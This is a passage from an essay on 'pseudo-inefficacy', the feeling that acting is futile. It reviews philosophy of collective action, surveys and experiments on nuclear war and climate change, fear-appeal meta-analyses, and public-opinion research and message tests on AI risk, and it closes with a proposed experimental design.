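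*When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), a blog post by the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, replies that we should compare the slack with the number of people who might change their behaviour for moral reasons. If the slack is larger, those people couldn't achieve anything even together, so it isn't puzzling that none of them can alone. If they could overcome the slack together, none of them should be so confident that it will absorb her contribution.

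That confidence may still be reasonable when there is good evidence about what the others will do. Even if another 200,000 people could sign the petition in the table, most of them probably won't, and a forecast of 900,000 signatures already reflects that. The fact that they could sign is a better reason to organise them than to sign alone. Parfit similarly says that someone who could have persuaded a group to do better ought to have done so, even if her own act was the best available to her.

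In a paper on voting, ethical consumption, political action and labour organising, Nye and his co-authors (2024) argue that the strength of our reasons to contribute must be proportional to the expected benefits. This matters to someone deciding which of two campaigns to join on a free evening. She couldn't choose between them based on a general duty to do her part, but she might be able to by comparing their expected benefits.

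### One person's emissions

In *It's Not My Fault* (2005), the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argued that climate change happens on such a massive scale that his own driving makes no difference to it. Gesang, in *Utilitarianism and Heuristics*, discusses a calculation that seems to show otherwise. If *d* is one person's emissions, *e* is the total amount of greenhouse gas responsible for climate change and *h* is the total harm, then that person's part of the harm is

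(*d* / *e*) × *h*

This calculation divides the total harm among people according to their share of the emissions, as the mistaken rescuer divided the miners among the four people on the platform. Gesang points out that it is not an expected-value calculation, because it ignores how likely any of the effects are.

The answer could still be correct if the harm is additive. Parfit accepts the use of shares only when each contribution has the same effect as the average one. If each extra tonne of carbon dioxide does more damage than the one before, the formula gives too low a figure for the next tonne. If one driver leaves the car at home but someone else buys the unused petrol at a lower price and burns it, the formula overstates the benefit. These possibilities can make one driver's effect larger or smaller, but the size of the climate problem alone can't reduce it to zero.

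### Helping without making the difference

Everyone in this dispute so far measures a contribution by comparing what happens with it to what would have happened without it. Nefsky (2016) thinks this comparison leaves something out. In *Featured Philosop-her*, a short account of her research, she argues that an act can help to bring about an outcome even if the outcome would have been the same without it. On her view, a causal contribution helps only if it makes progress towards the outcome, which a superfluous contribution doesn't.

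The water cart shows why the distinction is appealing. A pint poured into a cart with room to spare seems to help the wounded men, even if none of them could tell it was there, while a pint that makes the cart overflow doesn't. In an article on consumers' complicity, Katz takes a related view of harm, arguing that a purchase can contribute causally to a company's wrongdoing without making a difference to it.

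In *What Is the Point of Helping?*, Fanciullo replies that Nefsky's account has problematic results in some cases, and that these results may leave us with no reason to help in any case. He adds that even if we sometimes have a reason to act when we seem unable to make a difference, it can't be the one she identifies.

Nefsky's view explains why people who join a march of half a million don't feel foolish afterwards. It is less useful for deciding whether to go, because a person with one free Saturday also needs to know how much her presence would help. If the march would have the same effect without her, and she could spend the day on something that makes a difference, helping in Nefsky's sense seems a weak reason to march.

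### When a feeling of futility is "pseudo"

A feeling of futility counts as "pseudo" only if it persists or grows while the action's expected effect stays the same. Suppose somebody loses interest in the petition when the forecast falls from 1,000,000 signatures to 900,000. Her feeling follows a real fall in what her signature achieves. If the forecast instead stays at 1,000,000 but she hears about an earthquake abroad whose victims she can't help, her signature still saves a fifth of a life on average. If it now feels pointless, and more so with each further disaster she hears about, her sense of futility is pseudo-inefficacy.

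The expected effect is harder to hold constant when several dangers threaten the same people. Suppose a treaty would cut a city's risk of destruction in a nuclear war from 2% to 1%. If nothing else threatens the city, its chance of survival rises by one percentage point. If there is also a 50% chance that an unrelated flood will destroy it, the treaty raises its chance of survival by only half a point. The flood really does halve the benefit of the diplomats' work, even though they can't prevent it.

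An experiment on shared threats would therefore need to tell every participant the same cost, chance of success and benefit, and show only some of them a separate problem they can't affect. It should also ask everyone what they think their contribution will achieve. People who lower that estimate after reading about the other problem have a mistaken belief, and telling them the correct figure may be enough to change their minds. If people give the right figure and still feel that contributing is pointless, the problem is the feeling rather than a mistaken belief.

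## Surveys and experiments on nuclear war and climate change

Nobody appears to have run an experiment that directly tests pseudo-inefficacy in responses to nuclear war or climate change. Researchers have mostly studied the broader question of whether people who think action is futile also do less. When they do, the cause could be a misplaced feeling, a mistaken belief or a correct belief.

### Activists, survivalists and everyone else

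Much of the research on nuclear war dates from the early 1980s. Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed more than 50 studies, mainly surveys of American adults. In a Pittsburgh survey, people put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at about one in three on average. In a Chicago survey by Tyler and McGraw (1983), they put it at about one in two. About 70% of Americans rated their own chances of surviving a nuclear war as poor, up from about 40% in the 1950s. Yet most people said they seldom worried about nuclear war. 77% supported a freeze on nuclear weapons by both superpowers, but very few wrote to a politician, gave money or signed a petition.

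Two small groups did act. Antinuclear activists wrote letters and donated, while survivalists built shelters, stored food and water and planned how to evacuate their families. The table, based on Fiske's review, compares their beliefs with those of most people. The findings on the two groups come from Tyler and McGraw's study.

| Group | Can citizens prevent a nuclear war? | Could they survive one? | Worry |
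|---|---|---|---|
| Most people | No | No | Seldom |
| Antinuclear activists | Yes | No | More than most people, in some studies |
| Survivalists | No | Yes | Little |

Each active group did what it thought would work. Activists also felt more in control of their lives in general, but survivalists felt they had little control over theirs. A general sense of powerlessness evidently doesn't stop people from acting when a particular step, such as digging a shelter, seems useful.

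Activists differed from other people in more than their sense of efficacy. They thought about nuclear war for several minutes a day and pictured it in concrete detail, with screaming people and buildings on fire. Many were already active in other causes, and their friends and families supported what they did. Fiske (1987), in *People's Reactions to Nuclear War*, concluded that a sense of political efficacy and frequent thought about the issue appeared to distinguish people who were active. Her earlier review calls the correlation between efficacy and the intention to act "substantial by social science standards" but doesn't give a figure.

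Peace Magazine reported a study in which 70% of peace activists felt that they could have an impact on stopping the arms race. As many as 30% may therefore have been active without being sure that they could.

*The possibility of nuclear war*, a dissertation based on a questionnaire, found that people who believed citizens' efforts could work were more distressed about the threat by at least one measure. This fits poorly with the assumption that despair keeps people from acting. Perhaps people who think they can do nothing stop dwelling on the subject, or campaigning exposes people to frightening information. The sample was better educated than the general population, and the political climate at the time may have affected the answers.

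### Whether futility comes before inaction

In a survey, people who say that writing to their senator is pointless would look the same even if they had different reasons for saying so. One person may not write because she believes letters are pointless. Another may be busy and say they are pointless because it sounds better than admitting she didn't make the effort. A third may have written ten letters and decided they were pointless after the number of warheads went up.

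Action can also create confidence. Peace Magazine suggested that activists felt empowered because they knew how many other people were working for peace, which they were more likely to learn at a meeting than at home. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by following the same people for several years. If a feeling of futility stops people from acting, their confidence should fall before their activity does, whereas if it is an excuse, they should become inactive before they grow pessimistic about writing letters.

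In *Why Doesn't Everyone Work to Prevent Nuclear War*, Fuld and Nevin (1988) attributed the general lack of action to a feeling that what one person does makes no difference. They argued that education about the threat would probably fail unless it also gave people a sense of personal efficacy.

In November 1983, an enormous American television audience watched *The Day After*, a drama about the aftermath of a nuclear attack. According to Fiske, people thought more about nuclear war for a few weeks and became more pessimistic about food, medical care and their own survival. The film had essentially no effect on their policy preferences or sense of political efficacy. It didn't prompt large numbers of letters to Congress, though some people called antinuclear groups for information.

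After the broadcast, people also reported more hopelessness about nuclear war, whether or not they had watched. Greater hopelessness with no change in perceived efficacy is the closest result in this research to pseudo-inefficacy. But people may have felt hopeless about life after a nuclear war rather than about preventing one, and political action didn't clearly fall. *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war*, a University of Connecticut dissertation, found that people who felt more control over political events were more likely to watch, so comparing viewers with non-viewers could be misleading.

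In an experiment from the same research, which McClenney and colleagues later published, participants received a message about nuclear arms control that aimed to frighten them, strengthen their sense of efficacy or just inform them. Men who received the frightening message were less likely to act than men who received either of the others, while women who received it were more likely to act. McClenney and colleagues attribute this to a "macho" response to fear that men learn as they grow up. The women's response is evidence against the idea that fear without efficacy simply paralyses people.

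Fiske was more willing than most of her colleagues to defend inactive citizens. She wrote that remaining unworried and inactive "is not irrational" if people are correct that their activism would have no consequences. She also warned against confusing the size of a catastrophe with the realistic possibility of preventing it. The warning is fair, though even a very small chance of preventing a nuclear war could be worth an evening's work. Fiske thought nobody knew whether citizens' action would help, so neither activists nor inactive citizens could prove they were right.

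The surveys are also old. *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons* (2026), a review in *Perspectives on Psychological Science* of research since the Cold War, warns that nuclear threats may again be comparable to those of the Cold War's worst periods. Americans who grew up after 1991 may think about these threats quite differently from those who watched *The Day After*.

### Witte's model of frightening messages

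Fiske advised campaigners to pair frightening messages with actions that people could take and would expect to work. The communication researcher Kim Witte developed a similar idea into a theory, the extended parallel process model. She presented it in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (Witte, 1992) to explain why frightening messages sometimes persuade people and sometimes have the opposite effect.

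Suppose a woman reads that a dirty wound can cause tetanus. According to the model, she first judges the threat by considering how serious tetanus is and how likely she is to get it. If the threat seems trivial or unlikely, she stops paying attention. If it seems serious and likely, she becomes frightened and considers whether the recommended vaccine works (response efficacy) and whether she can get it (self-efficacy).

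A patient whose doctor warns her of a danger may be offered an injection against it. If she thinks that the injection works and that she can get it, she acts against the danger by having it, which Witte calls danger control. If she doubts either, she deals with her fear instead, for example by avoiding the subject or deciding that the doctor is exaggerating, which is fear control. On this account, a more frightening message helps when perceived efficacy is high and may backfire when it is low.

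The model would explain why people could expect to die in a nuclear war yet seldom think about it. But people who had never been very frightened would also seldom think about it, and Fiske suspected that psychologists who worried about nuclear war overestimated how much everyone else worried about it.

### What the experiments support

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. Frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the recommended direction by an average of 0.29 standard deviations compared with milder messages or none. The average was 0.43 when the message included a statement about efficacy and 0.21 when it didn't.

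This supports a weak version of Witte's idea, in which efficacy statements make frightening messages work better. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which frightening messages reliably backfired, so the evidence doesn't support the strong version, in which such messages backfire without efficacy statements. A few small experiments did seem to fit the strong version. In one by Self and Rogers (1990), a frightening message lowered people's intentions by 0.55 standard deviations when efficacy was low and raised them by 0.64 when it was high, but each comparison had only 42 people.

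The gap between 0.43 and 0.21 also comes from comparing different experiments, which may have differed in other ways. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, therefore separately analysed 19 comparisons, with 2,166 people, in which the efficacy information varied within the same experiment. Adding positive efficacy information to a frightening message raised intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.79 standard deviations compared with omitting it or saying something discouraging. This is much better evidence that beliefs about efficacy can cause action, although many of these studies measured intentions rather than behaviour.

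Bigsby and Albarracín also tested which kind of efficacy matters. In their main analysis of 158 comparisons, frightening messages worked better when they said the recommended action was effective (response efficacy). Telling people they were capable of taking the action (self-efficacy) made no clear difference. In the 19 stricter comparisons, information about both kinds of efficacy worked about as well as information about response efficacy alone (effect sizes of 0.81 and 0.73).

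That result goes against Witte's model, in which people need both beliefs. However, telling someone that she can give up smoking may not make her believe it. Bigsby and Albarracín cite an earlier analysis by Sheeran and colleagues (2014) of interventions that did change people's beliefs. Those that raised both kinds of perceived efficacy had an average effect of 0.98 standard deviations, compared with 0.38 for those that raised only response efficacy. These averages come from only seven and eight comparisons, and not all of the interventions were frightening messages, but they suggest that it is too early to dismiss self-efficacy.

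Only one experiment in Bigsby and Albarracín's collection, a study of exercise by Wurtele and Maddux (1987), varied information about response efficacy and self-efficacy independently. The frightening message had its largest effect on women's intentions when it came with no efficacy information (1.42 standard deviations). The effect was 1.22 with both kinds, 0.75 with response efficacy alone and −0.11 with self-efficacy alone. These figures are rough because each comparison had only 40 women, but they don't match the model's predictions.

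There is even less evidence about telling people that an action doesn't work, the nearest equivalent to a message of futility. Bigsby and Albarracín found only 17 comparisons that tested messages casting doubt on the action, and these did no clear harm. Researchers may have avoided such experiments because it seems unethical to discourage people from protecting their health.

About 80% of the messages in their analysis concerned health. A tetanus injection protects the person who gets it whether or not anyone else gets one, so a researcher can truthfully tell her that it works. An honest message about writing a letter to help prevent nuclear war could say only that the letter slightly raises the chance of success, and the large effects from health research may not carry over to a message like that.

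Tannenbaum and colleagues analysed 248 samples, 13 of which concerned the environment or society. In those 13, frightening messages had an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations, with a margin of error from almost zero to 0.45. Political campaigning usually has to be repeated, and they also found that frightening messages worked less well for actions people must repeat (0.21) than for those they take once (0.43).

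The analysis offers some support for the difference between men and women in the nuclear experiment. Frightening messages worked better in samples with more women, with an estimated effect 0.31 standard deviations larger in an all-female sample than in an all-male one. This difference doesn't explain why fear reduced action among the men in the experiment.

### Climate doom and climate action

Climate campaigners often appeal to fear. *Climate Catastrophe*, a thesis from New Zealand, describes a growing body of research that applies Witte's model to their messages. Many in their audience are already gloomy. In a 2021 survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, Hickman, Marks and colleagues found that 56% agreed that "humanity is doomed" and 75% said the future was frightening.

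Those answers don't show that most young people are fatalists, who believe the outcome will be the same whatever anyone does. Someone who thinks humanity is doomed if governments carry on as they are might join a march for that reason. To predict what people will do, researchers have to ask them why they are pessimistic.

Marlon, Bloodhart and colleagues (2019) surveyed American adults about global warming in *How Hope and Doubt Affect Climate Change Mobilization*. Some respondents doubted that people would do enough about it. Others had what the researchers call fatalistic doubt, the view that humans can't affect the outcome. People with more fatalistic doubt were less supportive of climate policies and less willing to take political action, while those who doubted that people would do enough were more supportive and more willing.

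This is good evidence against treating all pessimism as futility. A person who expects failure because others are idle may think that her own effort is needed. But the survey has the same limitation as those on nuclear war, because people who already oppose climate policies might justify their opposition by saying that nothing can be done. It also measured support and willingness, which are much easier to report than to act on.

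### A gloomy message in 63 countries

In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested 11 short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One presented grim facts about the effects of climate change to arouse negative emotions. Participants then reported their beliefs, their support for climate policies and whether they would share climate information on social media. A more demanding measure was an optional, tedious task of searching through rows of numbers. For each page participants completed, the researchers paid for an organisation to plant a tree.

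The gloomy message increased willingness to share information by 12.1%, more than any other intervention. None of the 11 interventions increased the number of trees people earned, and several reduced it.

Witte's model can't easily explain this pattern. It predicts that people controlling their fear should want to avoid the subject, but these people were more eager to tell their friends about it. Effort is a simpler explanation, since sharing a post takes seconds and checking numbers is dull. Some participants may also have lost patience after working through an intervention.

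A sense of futility could still have played a part. One tree contributes very little to the climate, and it might have seemed even less useful to someone who had just read about melting ice and failed harvests. The experiment can't test this because it didn't compare people who valued the tree differently but faced the same amount of work. It does show that more talk about a threat is poor evidence that people will do something tiring about it.

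Another intervention addressed futility more directly by describing cases where collective action had succeeded, but it didn't increase tree planting either. If doubts about collective efficacy were the main obstacle, we would expect this to help at least a little, though a few minutes of reading may not have changed those doubts much.

### Underestimating other people

Some people may think action is futile because they underestimate how many others would act. For *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action*, Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2024) surveyed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. Participants said whether they would contribute 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming, and guessed how many out of 100 people in their country would do the same. Worldwide, 69% said they would contribute, but the average guess was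 43%.

Suppose a climate fund will work only if 60% of people contribute. Someone who wrongly expects 43% to contribute will conclude that the fund will fail and keep her money. Her reasoning from that estimate is sound, and she may feel no sadness about people she can't help. Her mistaken estimate is therefore a rival to pseudo-inefficacy as an explanation of felt futility. It also calls for a different remedy, since she needs accurate information about her neighbours rather than help with her feelings.

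But the guess of 43% may be less wrong than it looks. Telling an interviewer that you would give up 1% of your income doesn't commit you to doing it, and some of the 69% who said they would give it up would surely change their minds when they had to pay. If only half of the population would really pay, the guess is off by 7 percentage points, while people's statements about themselves are off by 19.

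The same four economists reported better evidence in *Misperceived Social Norms and Willingness to Act Against Climate Change* (2024), which describes an experiment with American adults. Participants underestimated how many Americans tried to fight global warming and how many thought people should. Those who learned the true figures gave more to a climate charity and supported climate policies more strongly. The increase was largest among people sceptical about climate change. Because the researchers decided at random who received the information, prior differences in commitment can't easily explain the result.

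The 63-country experiment also included an intervention of this kind, which told people how many of their compatriots considered climate change a global emergency. It did not increase tree planting. The two results are compatible, because people in this experiment learned that others were worried, not that they acted, and they planted trees by checking rows of numbers rather than by giving away money. Together, the results suggest that correcting a misperception works for some kinds of action and not for others.

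It's also unclear whether the Americans gave more because their gifts seemed less futile. Someone who learns that 69% of people will contribute to a fund that needs 60% has more reason to be hopeful about the climate but less reason to think her own money will decide the outcome. She might give because she now expects the effort to succeed and wants to be part of it, or because she doesn't want to be in the minority who refuse. To find out, researchers would need to ask people both what they think their own gifts achieve and what they expect others to do.

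## What surveys and message tests show about AI risk

No published experiment appears to have told some people about harms from AI that they can't prevent and then measured what they do about harms they can prevent. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) used a measure that would suit such an experiment, counting real petition signatures and donations among 14,779 British adults. But it tested how well chatbots persuade people to support existing campaigns, such as one for nuclear disarmament, not how people respond to risks they can't prevent.

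Most other evidence comes from surveys and message tests, which rarely measure behaviour. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) drew on a database of about 1,800 survey questions about AI. The vast majority were about what people know or believe rather than what they feel or do.

### Control over AI and demand for regulation

*How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 American adults in June 2025. When asked how much control they thought they had over whether AI is used in their lives, 57% said not too much or none, 30% said some, and 13% said a great deal or quite a bit. The share who wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives was 61%, up from 55% a year earlier.

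Having little control over AI in your own life is different from believing that nobody can prevent a catastrophe, so those answers don't necessarily show despair. A woman whose bank uses AI to vet loan applications can't opt out, yet she may be confident that Congress could ban the practice. Her neighbour may keep AI out of his house entirely and still think that people can't stop a company from building a system it can't control, even by acting together.

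In another Pew survey, 53% of 3,488 US adults thought they had little or no control over the use of AI in their health care, according to Fierce Healthcare's *53% of US adults feel they have no say*. They were probably right, since few patients get to choose the software that reads their scans.

In a survey of 1,330 adults by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania in February and March 2026, 65% said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, 26% said "about the right amount" and 8% said "too much". The center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares these answers with those of 1,320 adults in June and July, most of whom had also answered the earlier survey.

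| Answer | February–March | June–July | Change in points (95% margin of error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% | 68% | +2.5 (−2.1 to +7.2) |
| AI's impact on the US over ten years will be negative | 42% | 39% | −2.4 (−7.2 to +2.4) |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 49% | 61% | +11.8 (+6.9 to +16.6) |

Only opposition to data centres clearly changed, rising while general pessimism about AI did not. Residents can sometimes block a data centre by going to a planning meeting, so objecting may seem more useful than worrying about AI in general. But they may just want to avoid higher electricity bills. In the spring, 38% of respondents expected AI to have a negative effect on household utility costs, and 14% expected a positive one.

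The spring survey provides the best available evidence linking concern to demand for action. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 83% of people who expected AI's impact to be "very negative" thought the government had done too little, compared with 43% of those who expected a "very positive" impact. If pessimism made people lose interest in regulation, we would expect the opposite pattern. However, someone who thinks it is now too late could also say the government has done too little, because she may think that inaction made the problem hopeless. Neither survey asked whether regulation would work or whether respondents thought they could influence it.

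Surveys by campaign groups also suggest that people can expect a technology to arrive and still want to restrain it. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that a majority of Americans expected somebody to develop superhuman AI, and nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. At least a fifth of adults must therefore hold both views. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters, 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Advocates chose the questions in both surveys, and respondents could agree with a proposal without giving up anything for it.

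People may also take no action because they underestimate how many others agree with them, as many do on climate change. Dreksler and colleagues suggest similar research on AI.

### Messages about jobs, children and extinction

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested which messages about AI would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. In October 2025, they showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, participants picked the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages.

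Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by messages about children. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, inequality and mental health did worse, and existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster) came last overall. It was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

This method ranks messages only against each other, so a message that comes last can still persuade some people to act. The test also had no comparison group that saw no message, so it can't show whether talk of extinction discourages anyone. Nobody signed a petition or contacted a representative as part of the test.

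Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for why existential risk performed poorly. People avoid reminders of death; they underestimate exponential growth, so fast progress in AI sounds unrealistic; and they engage less with dangers they can't connect to their own lives. The researchers acknowledge that they inferred these explanations from other fields and have no direct experimental evidence that they apply to AI.

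Avoidance of death fits the ranking least well, because messages about weapons of mass destruction presumably also make people think of dying, and they did better. Disbelief fits it better. Trippenbach and colleagues cite several surveys in which the public considered catastrophic risks from AI unlikely, but in Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years. A person who expects layoffs but not extinction would sensibly find the message about jobs more compelling.

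Experts' disagreements also show how someone could dismiss the danger without feeling helpless. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to analyse arguments about AI by guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. On existential risk, the guests differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about causes. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how quickly capable systems will arrive and whether people could recover from failures. Podcast guests are not typical citizens, but ordinary people may also be unmoved because they expect the problem to be manageable.

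Yampolskiy argues that permanently controlling a superintelligent system is as impossible as building a perpetual motion machine. If he is right, research on how to control such a system permanently will fail. But efforts to stop companies from building one could still work, so even this very pessimistic belief rules out only some kinds of action.

Some evidence also suggests that people see AI risk as distant and not personally relevant. For the University of Wisconsin report *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 Americans in October 2025 and asked how risky they thought AI would be for society, for the average American and for them personally. Of the five possible answers, 48.6% chose one of the top two for society, 34.7% for the average American and 24.1% for themselves.

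Most respondents were probably thinking of dangers other than human extinction, such as job losses in other people's industries. Someone who had extinction in mind could hardly think that AI was very risky for society but not for herself. The description of AI they read before answering gave self-driving cars and film recommendations as examples, which wouldn't have made many of them think of extinction.

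The evidence that people feel powerless about AI risk is mostly indirect. Trippenbach and colleagues report that people in a survey of about 10,000 across five countries saw AI as something that happens to them. Americans in focus groups cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the threat to political action, often thinking it was up to them to retrain. They may have felt that politics is useless, or just believed that careers are a private matter. Either way, they rarely made the connection to politics even on jobs, the theme that did best in the message test.

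The feeling that one's own contribution is futile also can't easily explain why messages about jobs did better than messages about extinction, because one letter to a senator has about as little chance of changing employment law as of changing the rules for AI laboratories. People might still think that governments can protect jobs but can't prevent extinction. To find out, researchers would need to ask people how likely each danger is, how much it would affect them, and how much a law and a letter could each reduce it. On the present evidence, disbelief and lack of personal relevance are better explanations than futility, though partly because researchers have measured them more often.

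Campaigners are already leading with familiar harms. The material for Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) opens with jobs, data centres and harm to children, and later turns to the threat AI itself poses to humans. It ends with proposed laws, including mandatory testing and an emergency "kill switch". That order may well work, but testing a message that combines all of these can't show whether people respond because the danger feels closer or because they have something to support. Trippenbach and colleagues warn that a campaign about children might end in age limits for chatbots and do nothing about catastrophic risks.

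### A talk about extinction at Harvard

People who attend a talk about extinction may respond differently from people who read one sentence about it in a survey. Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026 for *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that studies the danger from advanced AI, and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, after which the audience asked questions.

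About 180 people attended, and 89 of them answered both before and after. They estimated the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by one. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 didn't change it.

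The share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% before the event to 96% afterwards, a difference of about two people in a group of 89. The share who strongly agreed rose more clearly, from 73% to 85%.

These results give no sign that greater fear made people care less, but the audience was far from typical. They had chosen to attend an evening talk about how AI might kill everyone, and nearly half had already heard a great deal about the argument or considered themselves experts. In a 2024 survey, only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement about priorities. The audience may also have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, who co-wrote the study, even when answering anonymously.

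Views changed less in an earlier study of AI experts. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the experts' concern rose only slightly after they read articles on AI safety, too little to distinguish from chance. At Harvard, the largest increases were among people who had known little about the subject, and none of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate.

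Kestin and Soares also told respondents to assume that AI companies would "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention", so the estimates are of the danger if nobody steps in. A person could answer 95% and still be confident that an international treaty would prevent the disaster. Nobody measured whether the audience later donated, wrote to a politician or changed jobs, so the study can't show whether their higher estimates led to action or despair.

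### People who are already convinced

Surveys of the general public are a poor guide to despair among people who already work on AI risk. Trippenbach and colleagues mention this group only in a footnote, where they suggest that members of the AI safety community are unusual in being able to engage with messages about death and remain effective, and that this may deserve further research. If they are right, one reason could be that people who became too discouraged to work have left. Interviews with people still in the field would miss them. A useful study would follow new recruits for several years and ask those who leave why they left.

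Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and wrote the book with Soares, proposed a way to keep working when success seems very unlikely. In "Death With Dignity", a post on the forum LessWrong dated 1 April 2022, he wrote that humanity was not going to solve the problem of making advanced AI safe, though he left it unclear how much of this was an April Fools' joke. Since he described survival as out of reach, he suggested that people try to help humanity die with more dignity, which he measured by humanity's log-odds of survival.

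If *p* is the chance of survival, the odds are *p* / (1 − *p*), and the log-odds *L*, measured in bits, are

*L* = log₂(*p* / (1 − *p*))

Doubling the odds adds one bit, however low they started. The table compares three improvements, assuming a world population of 8 billion.

| Chance of survival, before and after | Gain in bits | Gain in percentage points | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
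| 0.001% to 0.002% | 1.0 | 0.001 | 80,000 |
| 1% to 2% | 1.0 | 1 | 80 million |
| 50% to 66.7% | 1.0 | 16.7 | 1.3 billion |

Measuring progress in log-odds is useful when several projects multiply each other's effects. Suppose the chance of survival is 0.01% and ten projects would each double it, together raising it to about 10%. The first project to finish adds only 0.01 percentage points and the last adds about 5, even though each doubles the chance and they could have finished in any order. In log-odds, each adds about one bit, so someone working on the first project can measure their progress in a way that doesn't depend on how bad things still look.

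Yudkowsky denied that he was telling people to accept death and stop trying, since stopping wouldn't improve the odds. But the name is easy to read that way. Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI risk, replied the same month in a post called "Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs". In card games, a losing player's outs are the cards that could still win the game. Ladish preferred playing to your outs because it keeps people looking for ways to win, and he worried that talk of dying would discourage them.

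Yudkowsky's post had already warned that people who plan only for worlds where they can win may make one convenient assumption after another, until their plans fit a world that almost certainly doesn't exist. A plan that needs five independent pieces of luck, each with a 10% chance, has a 1 in 100,000 chance of working. A card player avoids this mistake by counting the cards that could win her the hand, but nobody has a similar count for AI.

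People also can't use log-odds alone to decide how to spend their time, because a bit may be worth 80,000 lives or 80 million, depending on the starting point. Somebody choosing between work on AI and work on pandemics has to convert bits back into lives. And if counting bits makes progress feel the same at any odds, it may keep people on a nearly worthless project as easily as on a valuable one. Counting bits might relieve discouragement, but it doesn't show whether the discouragement was mistaken.

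### An experiment that would settle the question

A direct test would keep the effect of an action the same and change only whether people hear about a risk that the action can't reduce. For example, a charity might run classes that teach older people to recognise calls in which fraudsters use AI to imitate a relative's voice. Researchers could arrange for each $5 gift to pay for one person's place. Everyone in the study would read the same description of the class and the same estimate of how much it reduces the attendee's risk.

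One group would read nothing else. A second would also read about AI replacing translators, which the class does nothing to prevent. A third would instead read an equally long and unpleasant passage unrelated to AI. Comparing the third group with the first would show whether a bad mood alone reduces gifts, since unpleasant pictures also lowered warm glow in the experiments with children.

After participants had decided, researchers would ask them how much good they thought a gift would do, to tell pseudo-inefficacy from a mistaken belief.

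A version about extinction would be harder to design, because a second danger to the same people can reduce the value of preventing the first, as the flood did for the treaty. Researchers could limit this problem by giving the second danger only a 2% chance of killing everyone. That would reduce the benefit of preventing the first by just 2%, so a 20% fall in donations would be out of proportion. They could also replace the donation with a petition, though they would have to give everyone the same estimate of its chance of success.

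The experiment should measure real behaviour, whatever the action. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address before their signature counted. Conversations with a chatbot raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. But in the second experiment, conversations that gave information about the issue improved people's opinion of a petition the most and raised signatures the least. Measuring only warm glow or support for regulation could therefore lead to the wrong conclusion about action.

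That experiment also tested telling people how much impact their action would have. This increased signatures, but so did the seven other strategies, and their effects all fell within 7.5 points of each other. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) describes a related experiment in which a chatbot instructed to use information about impact persuaded more people to donate than professional canvassers did, by 6 percentage points. The experiment also compared a machine with humans, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the information.

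The experiment would also need many more people than most of those on pseudo-inefficacy. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, meaning that if the effect is real, the study has a four-in-five chance of finding a statistically significant difference. For a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

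where 1.96 comes from the usual significance threshold of 0.05 and 0.84 from the 80% power. The largest experiment with named children found a drop in warm glow of 0.24 standard deviations. To detect a drop of that size, researchers would need 2 × 7.84 / 0.0576, or about 270 people per group.

The effect on donations may well be smaller. If a drop of 0.24 in warm glow reduced giving only in proportion to the correlation of 0.30 in Mayorga's study, giving would fall by 0.24 × 0.30, or about 0.07 standard deviations. Detecting that would take about 3,000 people per group. With 270 per group, even a result of zero would not rule out a drop of up to 0.17 standard deviations, more than twice the expected drop. Three groups of 3,000 would total 9,000 people, fewer than Hackenburg and colleagues recruited.

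## Governments and companies that say acting alone is futile

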